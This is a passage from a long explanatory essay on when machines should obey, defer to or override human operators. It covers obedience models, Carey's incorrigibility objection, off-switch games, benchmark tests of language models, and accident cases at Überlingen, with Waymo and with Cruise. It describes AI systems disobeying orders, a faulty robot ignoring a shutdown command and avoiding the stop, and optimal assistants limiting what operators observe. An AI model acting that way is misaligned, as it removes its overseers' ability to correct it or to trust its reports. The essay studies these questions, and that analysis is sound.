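Maximum likelihood also limits the harm from misjudging how erratic she is. If the robot assumes the wrong β, its estimates of her wishes all grow or shrink in proportion, so its ranking of actions stays the same. For the theoretically best robot, the assumed β can change the decision. Suppose it starts out 95 per cent sure that north is better and she orders it south. If it assumes β = 2, it remains 72 per cent sure of north and disobeys, but if it assumes β = 1, its confidence falls to 26 per cent and it obeys.

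### When the robot has the wrong model of her

Milli and her co-authors simulated these robots with a noisily rational human (β = 2) who chose among 10 actions that differed in 10 features. They drew the human's wishes and the features at random. The maximum-likelihood robot did better than a blindly obedient one. Over time, its advantage rose towards the maximum, and its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders.

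The researchers then gave the robot the wrong list of features. A robot missing features the human cared about obeyed too little, and its advantage over a blindly obedient robot could turn negative, leaving her worse off. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, and still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

In the example of the three speeds, suppose the robot's software also includes stopping distance, which grows with the square of speed. Somebody who likes speed but dislikes long stopping distances may well prefer 4 miles per hour, so the order now makes sense and the robot obeys. Milli and her co-authors therefore advised designers to err on the side of too many features, since an extra feature gives the robot another possible reason for an order, and a sensible order looks like a mistake when the relevant feature is missing.

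The simulated human followed the formula, so these results test the theory but not its account of people. Later work has found that account weak. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming a person was noisily rational when she was irrational in some other way harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself. One simulated person was short-sighted and chose a small reward nearby because she could not see a larger one further off. A robot that assumed she had considered both would conclude that she did not want the larger one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposed a replacement that allows for people making the same mistake consistently, and this model predicted human behaviour better.

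The harm from a slightly wrong model of a person depends on the error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in a robot's model of a person can produce a huge error in the wishes it infers. Their proof places the error on exactly the actions the robot observed, which is unlikely in practice. They also proved that the average squared error in the inferred wishes is at most proportional to the error in the model if, roughly, an action never becomes more attractive again once a change in the person's wishes has made it less so. This assumption fails in some simple navigation problems, but where it holds, better models of people lead to better inferences.

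A larger experiment suggests that an assistant can infer what real people want if its designers drop the noisily rational formula. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10^400 possible houses they had in mind. When a player broke a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other excess blocks. Players needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and rated it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. The assistant used a model of human play that combined imitation of recorded players with planning. A version close to the noisily rational formula predicted real players' actions very poorly and built houses much faster than they did. Misplaced blocks in Minecraft are easier to undo than many wrong actions on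 a street.

### Detecting the wrong model

Milli and colleagues proposed a test a robot could run on itself. For a trial period, it obeys every order and works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always agree with a single order, so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing. The robot starts to use its own judgement only if it passes, and otherwise keeps obeying.

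If the operator orders 4 miles per hour in three of the first ten rounds, the robot whose software considers only speed agrees with at most seven orders and fails the test. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots with missing features and left the other robots' results about the same.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed a more gradual method for a robot arm. A person might push the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the arm's software may not include distance from the table among the features she could care about. If none of its explanations fits the push, the arm lowers its confidence in all of them and learns less from it. Bobu and her colleagues acknowledged that a wrong model can look like slight noise in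 the person's behaviour, especially when the software has many possible explanations. Adding features therefore makes a robot more obedient, but may also make it harder to discover that the right feature is still missing.

### Carey's objection

All these guarantees depend on some part of the robot's model being right. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens when a programmer makes an error elsewhere. Its example, roughly adapted to deliveries, has a robot that can take the normal route, worth 1, or a short cut, worth 2. The short cut crosses a flower bed. There is a 50 per cent chance that the operator cares about the flowers, in which case crossing it does 52 units of damage and the trip is worth −50. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the robot counts the damage as a benefit.

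The faulty robot takes the short cut whatever she orders, because its software rates it above the normal route whether or not she cares about the flowers. The damage occurs in 5 per cent of cases, for an average loss of 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is −1.05.

A shutdown command does not help her if the robot treats it as evidence about her wishes. Her orders cannot correct the sign, so the faulty robot drives on. If the designers instead program the robot to halt on command regardless of its calculations, she can order the normal route and halt any robot that takes the short cut. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

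The trial period can miss such a fault. Carey imagined software that confuses two actions, one good and one bad. If the software records "stop" and "slow to a crawl" as the same action, it will appear to predict every stop command. After passing the trial, it may slow to a crawl each time its operator tells it to stop.

The probabilities and losses are invented, so the negative average is not a forecast. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described a debate over whether learning from a shutdown is desirable, as Milli and her co-authors thought, or a flaw, as Carey thought. Carey also warned that a faulty robot may avoid situations in which the stop works, even if the stop is unconditional.

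### Tests on current AI systems

A full test of the 2017 argument would give an AI system both right and wrong orders and count how often it was right when it disobeyed. Recent experiments each cover part of this test.

Language models that write code often follow orders they could have recognised as wrong. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 faulty programs to repair, once with a correct diagnosis of the fault and once with a confident diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code. Their counts give these success rates:

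| Model | Repaired with the correct diagnosis | Repaired with the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the same models whether the wrong diagnoses were correct, the models mostly said no. The gap in the table exaggerates the harm from obedience, because a correct diagnosis gives away much of the answer. A fairer comparison is with no diagnosis. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none, so they would have done better to ignore it. The models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and newer ones have since been released.

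A user's opinion should count as evidence, but only in proportion to her reliability. If a system has no view of its own and she is right 88 per cent of the time, it should become 88 per cent confident in what she says. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tested whether language models go further. They compared each model's stated probabilities with those that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would give from the model's own earlier answers. They also found that an opinion moved the models more when it came from the user than from a third party. In most of the models that reacted too strongly to evidence, this deference significantly increased the error. In models that reacted too weakly, it sometimes reduced the error by accident. The tasks concerned moral judgements, cultural norms and how conversations would end, so they measured beliefs rather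 than actions.

In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can resist a bad order and still accept being held back. In one game, they told twelve models to take one marshmallow immediately, although waiting would earn two. In the other, they told the models to wait for three marshmallows, although taking at the start would earn fifteen. Seven models mostly obeyed both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly resisted both. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the order to take and obeyed the order to wait in all 20 trials of each game.

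These scores don't show that the two models have the combination a designer would want. Both waited in every trial of both games, so a model that simply preferred waiting would have scored the same. The games also never established that the user wanted the model to collect marshmallows. For a robot that infers wishes from orders, an emphatic instruction to wait is good evidence that the user wanted it to wait. Bühler and colleagues also cautioned that the models only wrote down their choices and might behave differently if those choices had real effects.

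The most encouraging results come from tasks in which the system can check what the user says. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a software agent to delete a folder and says it is empty. Among 27 earlier agents that reliably carried out such requests when the claim was true, the average agent deleted the folder in 95 per cent of runs when the claim was true and in 28 per cent when the folder's record listed one item. When the user didn't say the folder was empty, these agents deleted the folder with one item in 67 per cent of runs. The newest models tested, from the Claude and GPT families, never acted on a false claim.

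Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent look up the facts when it can and ask the user when it can't. The 2017 model doesn't let the robot ask, though asking often makes disobedience unnecessary. The robot that is 72 per cent sure she meant north earns 2.88 on average by going north against her order. If a question would reliably reveal her mistake, asking first earns 4 minus the loss from the delay and the use of her time, so the robot should ask whenever that loss is below 1.12.

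## What changes when operator and machine know different things

In the obedience model of Milli and her co-authors, the operator and the robot see the same situation, but on a street they often don't. The robot may detect a cyclist behind a van while the operator has an alert about a fire engine, and a decision based on only one of these facts could be wrong. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows when a machine should defer in such cases. It extends the Off-Switch Game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the human knows everything the robot knows.

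### How the game works

The game has four parts:

- State: the facts that determine whether an action will turn out well. Chance selects the state, and both parties know how likely each one is.
- Observations: each party sees some of these facts. Either may have private information.
- Moves: as in the Off-Switch Game, the machine can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer to the human.
- Shared payoff: both parties receive the same score. It depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead, but not on who made the decision.

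The human and the machine play a single round, and the human reasons perfectly and can answer without lowering the score. Garber and colleagues looked for the pair of strategies with the highest average score.

In this game, a machine that acts without asking also disables its off switch. The human can block an action the machine has proposed, but nobody can interrupt one that has begun. Her off switch therefore works more like a veto than like a command to stop a machine halfway across a road.

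### The file-deletion example

A user (the operator) wants a software assistant (the local agent) to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Another program has written either "legacy" code, which works on 1.0, or "modern" code, which works on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

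| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the old system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the new one, version 2.0. A successful deletion is worth more on version 2.0 because it runs faster.

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

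The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues found that no other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant therefore has a reason to act without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

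If the user knew both facts, she would run the code only when it matched her system, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Missing information therefore lowers the pair's average by 1 when the assistant always waits. Letting the assistant act alone on legacy code recovers 0.75 of that, and a one-bit report, "legacy" or "modern", recovers all of it.

The assistant could also have a veto without the power to act alone. The same payoffs give the value of that arrangement and of several others:

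| What the assistant does | Average result |
|---|---|
| Decides everything alone | 0.5 |
| Always waits for the user's decision | 1 |
| Refuses to run legacy code, asks about modern code | 1.25 |
| Runs legacy code at once, asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| Reports the type of code, then waits | 2 |

Reporting adds 1 to the pair's payoff if the assistant would otherwise always wait, but only 0.25 if the assistant already runs legacy code by itself. Reporting also takes more of the user's time, because she has to answer every time instead of half the time. If each answer lowers the payoff by k, reporting yields 2 − k and acting alone on legacy code yields 1.75 − k/2, so reporting is better as long as k is below 0.5.

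The user can also send information to the assistant. If she tells it which version she has, it can make every decision itself and earn 2. She would need to tell it only once, since her operating system stays the same from one job to the next. A person's tastes are harder to put into a message. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats a set of her past choices as the message and allows for errors in her judgement.

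### Who should decide

Garber and colleagues proved that if either the human or the robot knows everything relevant that the other knows, the pair lose nothing by letting the better-informed one make every decision. This holds even if neither knows the full state. The original Off-Switch Game is a special case, in which the human is better informed and the robot can always defer.

The result can also favour the machine. An assistant that can look up the version number itself doesn't need to ask the user. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, notes that a machine that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. It also explains why the follower can safely have the final say in Hornig and Mirsky's guide-dog game, where the follower knows everything the leader knows about the actions.

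Garber and colleagues constructed a case in which each party knows something the other doesn't and, perhaps surprisingly, the machine asks less often when its operator knows more. The operating system now has three equally likely versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

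Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is 1, because running the code is then worth −0.75 on average, and agrees if it is 2. The assistant does best to ask every time, which gives an average result of (3 + 3) ÷ 6 = 1.

If she can see the full version number, she still refuses on version 1.0 but agrees on version 1.1, where the code is worth +0.5 on average. For type A code, both decisions are wrong, because she blocks a gain of 1 and allows a loss of 2. The assistant does better to run type A code without asking, which yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 over the three versions, compared with −2 + 3 = 1 if it asks. It still asks about type B code, because she always decides correctly about it. The average result rises to 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33.

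Her extra information would have helped even if the assistant had kept asking every time, since the average would then have been 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17. If the assistant had also reported the type of code, the average would have been 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.67.

Giving the machine less information can also make it ask less often. In another of their examples, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a program. For a novice programmer, this is worth 2 if there are few bugs, 3 if there are some and 4 if there are many. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 and 2, because the assistant may introduce new bugs. An assistant that can distinguish all three cases asks unless there are many bugs. One that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few. In the two cases it can't tell apart, acting without asking yields a total of 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, while asking yields only the novice's 3 + 4 = 7,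 since the expert would refuse.

Limited communication can have the same effect. Suppose an assistant can encounter three kinds of case but has only two labels for reporting them. It may do best to give two of the kinds their own labels and ask about those, and to handle the third kind without asking, because a label shared by two kinds would be less useful. With three labels, it could report every kind and always ask. Under the payoffs Garber and colleagues printed for this example, asking every time and asking less are equally good, but a small increase in one payoff makes asking less the better choice.

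Giving either the operator or the machine more information never reduces the best result the pair can achieve. A designer who measures safety by how often the machine asks could therefore reject an improvement, or could blur a sensor to make the machine defer more and find that it defers less. Garber and colleagues left open how often such reversals occur outside constructed examples. They also proved that finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large system.

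### Questions that work as warnings

In the best strategy for the file-deletion example, the user concludes that the code is modern when the assistant asks a question. People may not draw such conclusions, particularly if they see many questions.

In an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), a warehouse robot is about to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed when its sensors detect that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The floor operator can't see the damage and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would let the robot proceed despite the damage.

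They lose 100 if the robot asks. If the operator treats the question as routine, she will say yes, so the robot gains nothing by asking. It goes ahead without asking, and the load probably falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she halts it and they lose 100 instead of an average of 840. Without that understanding, she would halt it only if she already thought the chance of a hazard was above 34 per cent.

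The robot is also unsure whether this operator would mind the damage. If she would believe its question, it should ask whenever the chance that she would want to stop is more than 100 ÷ 840, or about 12 per cent. Her own estimate of the hazard doesn't affect this threshold, because she learns from the question that the hazard is real.

Tong also considered repeated rounds. The operator may learn from falling loads that fast retrievals are dangerous, or the robot may ask even though she will say yes this time, so that she is more cautious next time. Both remedies allow at least one hazardous retrieval first. Tong suggests making questions credible or rare, so that each one is informative. Users of Claude Code approve the great majority of its permission prompts, so they are unlikely to see another prompt as a warning.

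The robot in this model can go ahead or ask, but cannot refuse. A robot with a veto could leave the item on the shelf without relying on the operator to interpret a question. It would still have to guess that she cared more about keeping the load from falling than about speed.

Garber and colleagues also studied an operator who infers nothing from the fact that she is being asked. The reversals described above still occur, and giving her more information can now make the result worse. In one example, a coarse view leads her to approve a mixed group of cases, and the assistant blocks the worse half. A more detailed view leads her to refuse some of those cases, including good ones that the assistant would have let through, and the average result falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

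An assistant in that position has a reason to limit the detail its operator sees, even though it shares her goals. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis on the same family of games, identifies three separate factors that can lead an optimal assistant to interfere with what a person observes. A designer who relies on an assistant's reports therefore can't assume they are complete just because the assistant shares the operator's goals.

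### When the machine is faulty

The case for letting the machine act alone depends on the machine being accurate and its objective matching the operator's. We can use the file-deletion payoffs to test each condition.

Suppose the assistant has the right goals but sometimes confuses legacy and modern code. The average results are then:

| Chance of confusing the two | Always waits | Refuses "legacy", asks about the rest | Runs "legacy", asks about the rest | Reports the type, then waits |
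|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.80 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last column assumes that the user knows the error rate and weights the reports accordingly. She then never does worse than if she always decided alone, because she can ignore the reports. If she instead believes every report, an error rate of 30 per cent lowers the average to 0.95, slightly worse than having no reports.

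The assumption about goals is harder to satisfy. Garber and colleagues keep the original game's assumption that the machine is already trying to do what the human wants, but *Corrigibility Transformation* calls building such a machine a difficult open problem. Garber and colleagues also acknowledge that a payoff function may omit some of what people care about, so the highest-scoring strategy may not be the best one for the human.

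An assistant with the wrong goals can do far more damage than the table allows. It might delete the backups as well, for example. Let q be the probability that its goals or judgement are faulty, and D the resulting loss compared with always waiting. Letting it act alone gains 0.75 with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so always waiting is better when

qD > 0.75(1 − q).

| Loss if the assistant is faulty (D) | Always waiting is better if q is above |
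|---|---|
| 1.25 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 7.0% |
| 100 | 0.74% |
| 1,000 | 0.075% |

The first row describes an assistant that always confuses the two kinds of code but does nothing worse. If the loss is 100, a fault in roughly one assistant in 135 is enough to cancel the benefit.

An assistant that can only refuse can do limited damage, however bad its goals are. At worst, it blocks modern code and lets the user approve legacy code, which gives an average of −0.25, or 1.25 worse than always waiting. When the assistant works properly, the veto gains only 0.25 over always waiting, but it is still worthwhile if q, the probability that the assistant has bad goals, is below about 17 per cent. This assumes that nothing bad happens when the code doesn't run.

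False reports can also do only limited harm if the assistant can send only "legacy" or "modern". A user who believes an assistant that always lies gets an average of −1.5, which is 2.5 worse than with no reports. An honest assistant's reports gain her 1, so reporting is worthwhile if q, the chance that the assistant always lies, is below about 29 per cent. In this example, reporting gains more than giving the assistant authority to act. When a faulty assistant could do serious damage, reporting also remains worthwhile at a much higher risk of a fault than giving it authority does. But an assistant that can write anything may be able to persuade the user to do something worse than run the wrong code.

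### How the two camps read the result

Defenders of the unconditional stop can accept the arithmetic and still object to letting the machine act alone. The machine would have to estimate q and D itself, and a faulty machine may well estimate that it is sound. On this view, when the operator lacks information that the machine has, the machine should report it and leave the decision to the operator.

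Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, developed this position into a design. The machine has five objectives in strict order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

The weight on waiting is so large that no gain on the task can outweigh it. Nayebi proved that a machine with this weighting always waits in a version of Garber and colleagues' game that includes messages, whatever each party knows and even if the human makes mistakes. In the file-deletion example, the machine would earn 1 if it couldn't send a message and 2 if it could report the type of code.

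The third objective penalises false statements but not silence, so a machine can satisfy it fully by saying nothing. In the file-deletion example, only the lowest-priority objective gives the assistant a reason to report. If a designer specified the task badly, the machine might still wait but leave out a fact the operator needs.

Nayebi also proved that a machine can accept correction and still do more harm than good, since the operator may approve a harmful action. The proof that this design benefits people on balance only holds if the operator switches the machine off whenever the available evidence favours it. The user in the file-deletion example meets that standard by assumption, but most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command shown on their screens. For machines that learn these objectives imperfectly over many rounds, Nayebi's proofs limit the probability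 of a violation but do not rule it out.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to shutdown impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance. One measure of this loss comes from the file-deletion example, where always waiting without reports reduces the average from 1.75 to 1, or by 43 per cent. Thorstad also argues that the evidence for catastrophic resistance to shutdown is weaker than its proponents suggest. If so, q may be small for the worst kind of fault, but even a small q matters if D is large enough.

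An unconditional stop doesn't require the machine to ask before every action. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk without asking but drops it when told to. The file-deletion assistant could similarly run legacy code at once and halt on command. If the user could halt a faulty assistant nine times in ten before it did any damage, the average loss would fall from 100 to 10. She could then let it run legacy code without asking at any q below 7 per cent, instead of 0.74 per cent. Garber and colleagues' game leaves out this option because, in that game, a machine that acts also disables the switch.

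Defenders of local refusal can point out that a machine's private information is often a reason not to act, as with the broken bracket. A veto lets the machine use that information without doing anything the operator hasn't approved. The machine could also use Mirsky's mediation step to report what it has seen, so the operator could correct a false refusal. The file-deletion case supports a silent veto only modestly. The veto raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.25, and it becomes worse than always waiting once the assistant confuses the two kinds of code more than one time in six.

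*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models many rounds in which the machine chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or check its work. Overman and Bayati proved that, under certain conditions, a machine that benefits from asking less cannot make the human worse off by doing so. The main condition is that when either party's own choices change its result, a single shared score must reflect that change. Asking must also be burdensome in a particular sense.

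Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as requirements for designers. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, a machine learned to consult a simulated human near the lava, the human learned to check the machine there, and they avoided every patch. The human didn't know the machine's destination and could only choose at random among moves that avoided the lava. In a second test, two language models played the machine and the human, and training reduced safety violations in tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock.

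The guarantee covers repeated decisions, unlike the file-deletion example, but it assumes that both parties know the full situation. It also gives the human no way to override a machine that chooses to act, so her safety depends on whether the machine asks her first. This restriction is deliberate. It models settings where forced intervention is impractical, so a designer who can build a working stop control doesn't have to accept it.

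## Accidents and errors in which one side lacked a decisive fact

In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, the assistant can supply the missing fact with a one-word report. In three real cases, the side that lacked the decisive fact received it too late or got a wrong answer. A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, killed 71 people, a robotaxi in Austin passed a school bus without hurting anyone, and a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian. These cases can show how a rule fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

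### Überlingen: two instructions for one crew

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at right angles, both at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich, the operator in this case, was responsible for both aircraft. The Tupolev's crew was the local agent.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects other aircraft independently of the controller. It first alerts the crew to traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues an instruction to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate their instructions so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

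The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar data.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
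| 34 | The Boeing's crew switch off the autopilot and start down |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is telling them to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and this time the crew acknowledge it |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the controls forward again |
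| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew tell the controller that they are making a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had both the controller's instruction and the onboard advice, but the controller heard nothing about the onboard advice until 13 seconds before the collision, when the Boeing's crew radioed him. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. Chris Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) notes that the controller's colleague had gone to rest, leaving him to cover three roles. The BFU found that the company's management had tolerated this practice at night for years.

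The controller's plan could have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The Tupolev would then have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it. The onboard advice could have worked too, and according to Switzerland's comments on the investigation, simulations showed that it would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed it accurately. The four combinations are:

| | Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs |
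|---|---|---|
| Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Collision | They move apart |
| Boeing stays level, as the controller expects | Tupolev passes beneath | Tupolev passes above |

The crews' combination of responses was the only one that would bring the aircraft to the same height. If both crews had followed the same source of instructions, either source could have kept the aircraft apart.

The Tupolev's crew could probably also have avoided the collision simply by ignoring both instructions and staying at 36,000 feet. The Boeing took 12 seconds to reach a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. If it had held that rate for the remaining 22 seconds, it would have been roughly 700 feet below the Tupolev when their paths crossed.

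Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the advice to climb because they had already descended to 35,500 feet and the controller had told them the other aircraft was above them. That explains why they might have distrusted the advice late in the descent, but not at the start, when TCAS issued it just as they began to descend. Russia also pointed out that the Boeing's crew were on the same radio frequency and could hear the controller ordering the Tupolev down. To use that information, the Boeing's crew would have had to realise that a call to another flight concerned the aircraft on their own display, and then disregard TCAS within seconds.

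### The precedence rule

The rules did not make clear whom the Tupolev's crew should obey. The BFU called the regulations on TCAS incomplete and "partially contradictory", and found that these flaws had passed from the international rules into those of national authorities, manufacturers and airlines. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the ambiguous international rules differently.

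Three months after the accident, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees. ICAO's procedures now require this unless following the advice would endanger the aircraft. The crew must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and must tell the controller as soon as their workload allows. The controller must then not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over.

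There are good reasons to prefer the onboard system in the final seconds. It gives both crews compatible instructions at once, whereas a controller has to speak to them in turn. The Zurich controller's first instruction alone took almost eight seconds. TCAS also issues its advice when normal separation has already broken down, often because a controller has missed something. In those cases, a rule that put the controller first would rely on the same person to correct the mistake in time.

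The rule gives the crew more than a veto, because they must carry out the onboard system's manoeuvre as well as decline the controller's. The controller does not know about the onboard system's advice until the crew have time to report it. According to Johnson's review, the BFU recommended in 2004 that aircraft transmit TCAS advice to controllers automatically.

A crew may still obey the controller instead of TCAS. On 10 June 2011, a Beechcraft business jet was climbing out of Zurich towards an Airbus A319 that was descending on a nearly opposite course. The jet's TCAS issued a climb advisory, which the crew followed for 14 seconds. The Geneva controller then told them to descend, and they obeyed, although the advisory remained valid for another 18 seconds. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft came within 0.6 nautical miles and 50 feet of each other, and Swiss investigators found a high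 risk of collision.

The TCAS advisory was for a climb of 1,500 to 2,000 feet per minute, so the jet could have gained 450 to 600 feet in those 18 seconds. The order of precedence was clear by then, but the crew still had to apply it while a controller was urgently telling them to do the opposite.

### Austin: a question the car could not answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. It was the first vehicle to do so, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

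The car prompted a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, four of them before the assistant answered. There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, so it is unclear whether the assistant misread the picture, misunderstood the question or made some other mistake.

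Waymo says that its cars can reject a remote assistant's advice, but this car had asked because it could not settle the matter itself. An invented calculation shows how little protection the right to reject then gives. Suppose assistants answer this question wrongly 2 per cent of the time. If the car updates its belief correctly after hearing "No", the results are:

| Car's estimate that the signals are active, before asking | After the assistant says "No" |
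|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 99% | 67% |

A car that acts on the likelier possibility rejects the answer only in the last row, where it is 99 per cent sure. But when it is that sure, it has little reason to ask. The car is most likely to accept a wrong answer in the cases where it is most likely to ask.

The car could be more cautious if it weighed the harm of a mistake as well as its probability. If wrongly passing a bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, a car that put the odds at 50 per cent before asking should pass after a "No" only if assistants are wrong less than about once in 100 answers.

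The result in Austin would have been the same if the assistant had complete authority, or if either side could stop the car but the car accepted the assistant's answer in place of its own assessment. Under a stricter version of that second rule, the assistant could keep the car waiting, but a "No" alone would not release it. The car would also need its own evidence, such as a clear view of folded stop arms, or an answer from a second assistant who had not seen the first reply.

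That stricter rule would cause false refusals. A car might wait behind a parked bus with no children nearby, and if its cameras could not confirm that, a person would have to intervene. The delay is probably worth accepting where children may be crossing, but less so at every unusual arrangement of cones.

In December 2025 Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update to fix their behaviour near school buses. It said it had completed the update in November, almost two months before the incident. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that Austin had recorded at least two dozen violations, and that Waymo had refused the school district's request to stop operating while its buses were running. Waymo said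 that none of the events had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars performed better than human drivers around school buses.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. These counts do not separate software errors from assistants' wrong answers, and the two need different remedies. Better recognition of stop arms would reduce the number of questions sent to assistants, but it would not correct wrong answers to the remaining questions. The NTSB's investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would put its findings in early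 2027.

### San Francisco: a car that did not wait

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. It stopped, then moved off again with her underneath.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car's software misread the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, but it should have stayed where it was. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that the car's map also had the edge of the lane wrong. The car was already in the outermost lane and could otherwise have counted that as an acceptable place to stop.

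Remote staff in Arizona, perhaps 700 miles away, supported the cars but did not watch each one continuously. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the investigators' timelines:

| Seconds after the car hit her | What the car did | What remote staff could see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hit her at 18.6 mph and recorded a side impact | No live view |
| 1.78 | Came to a stop | No live view |
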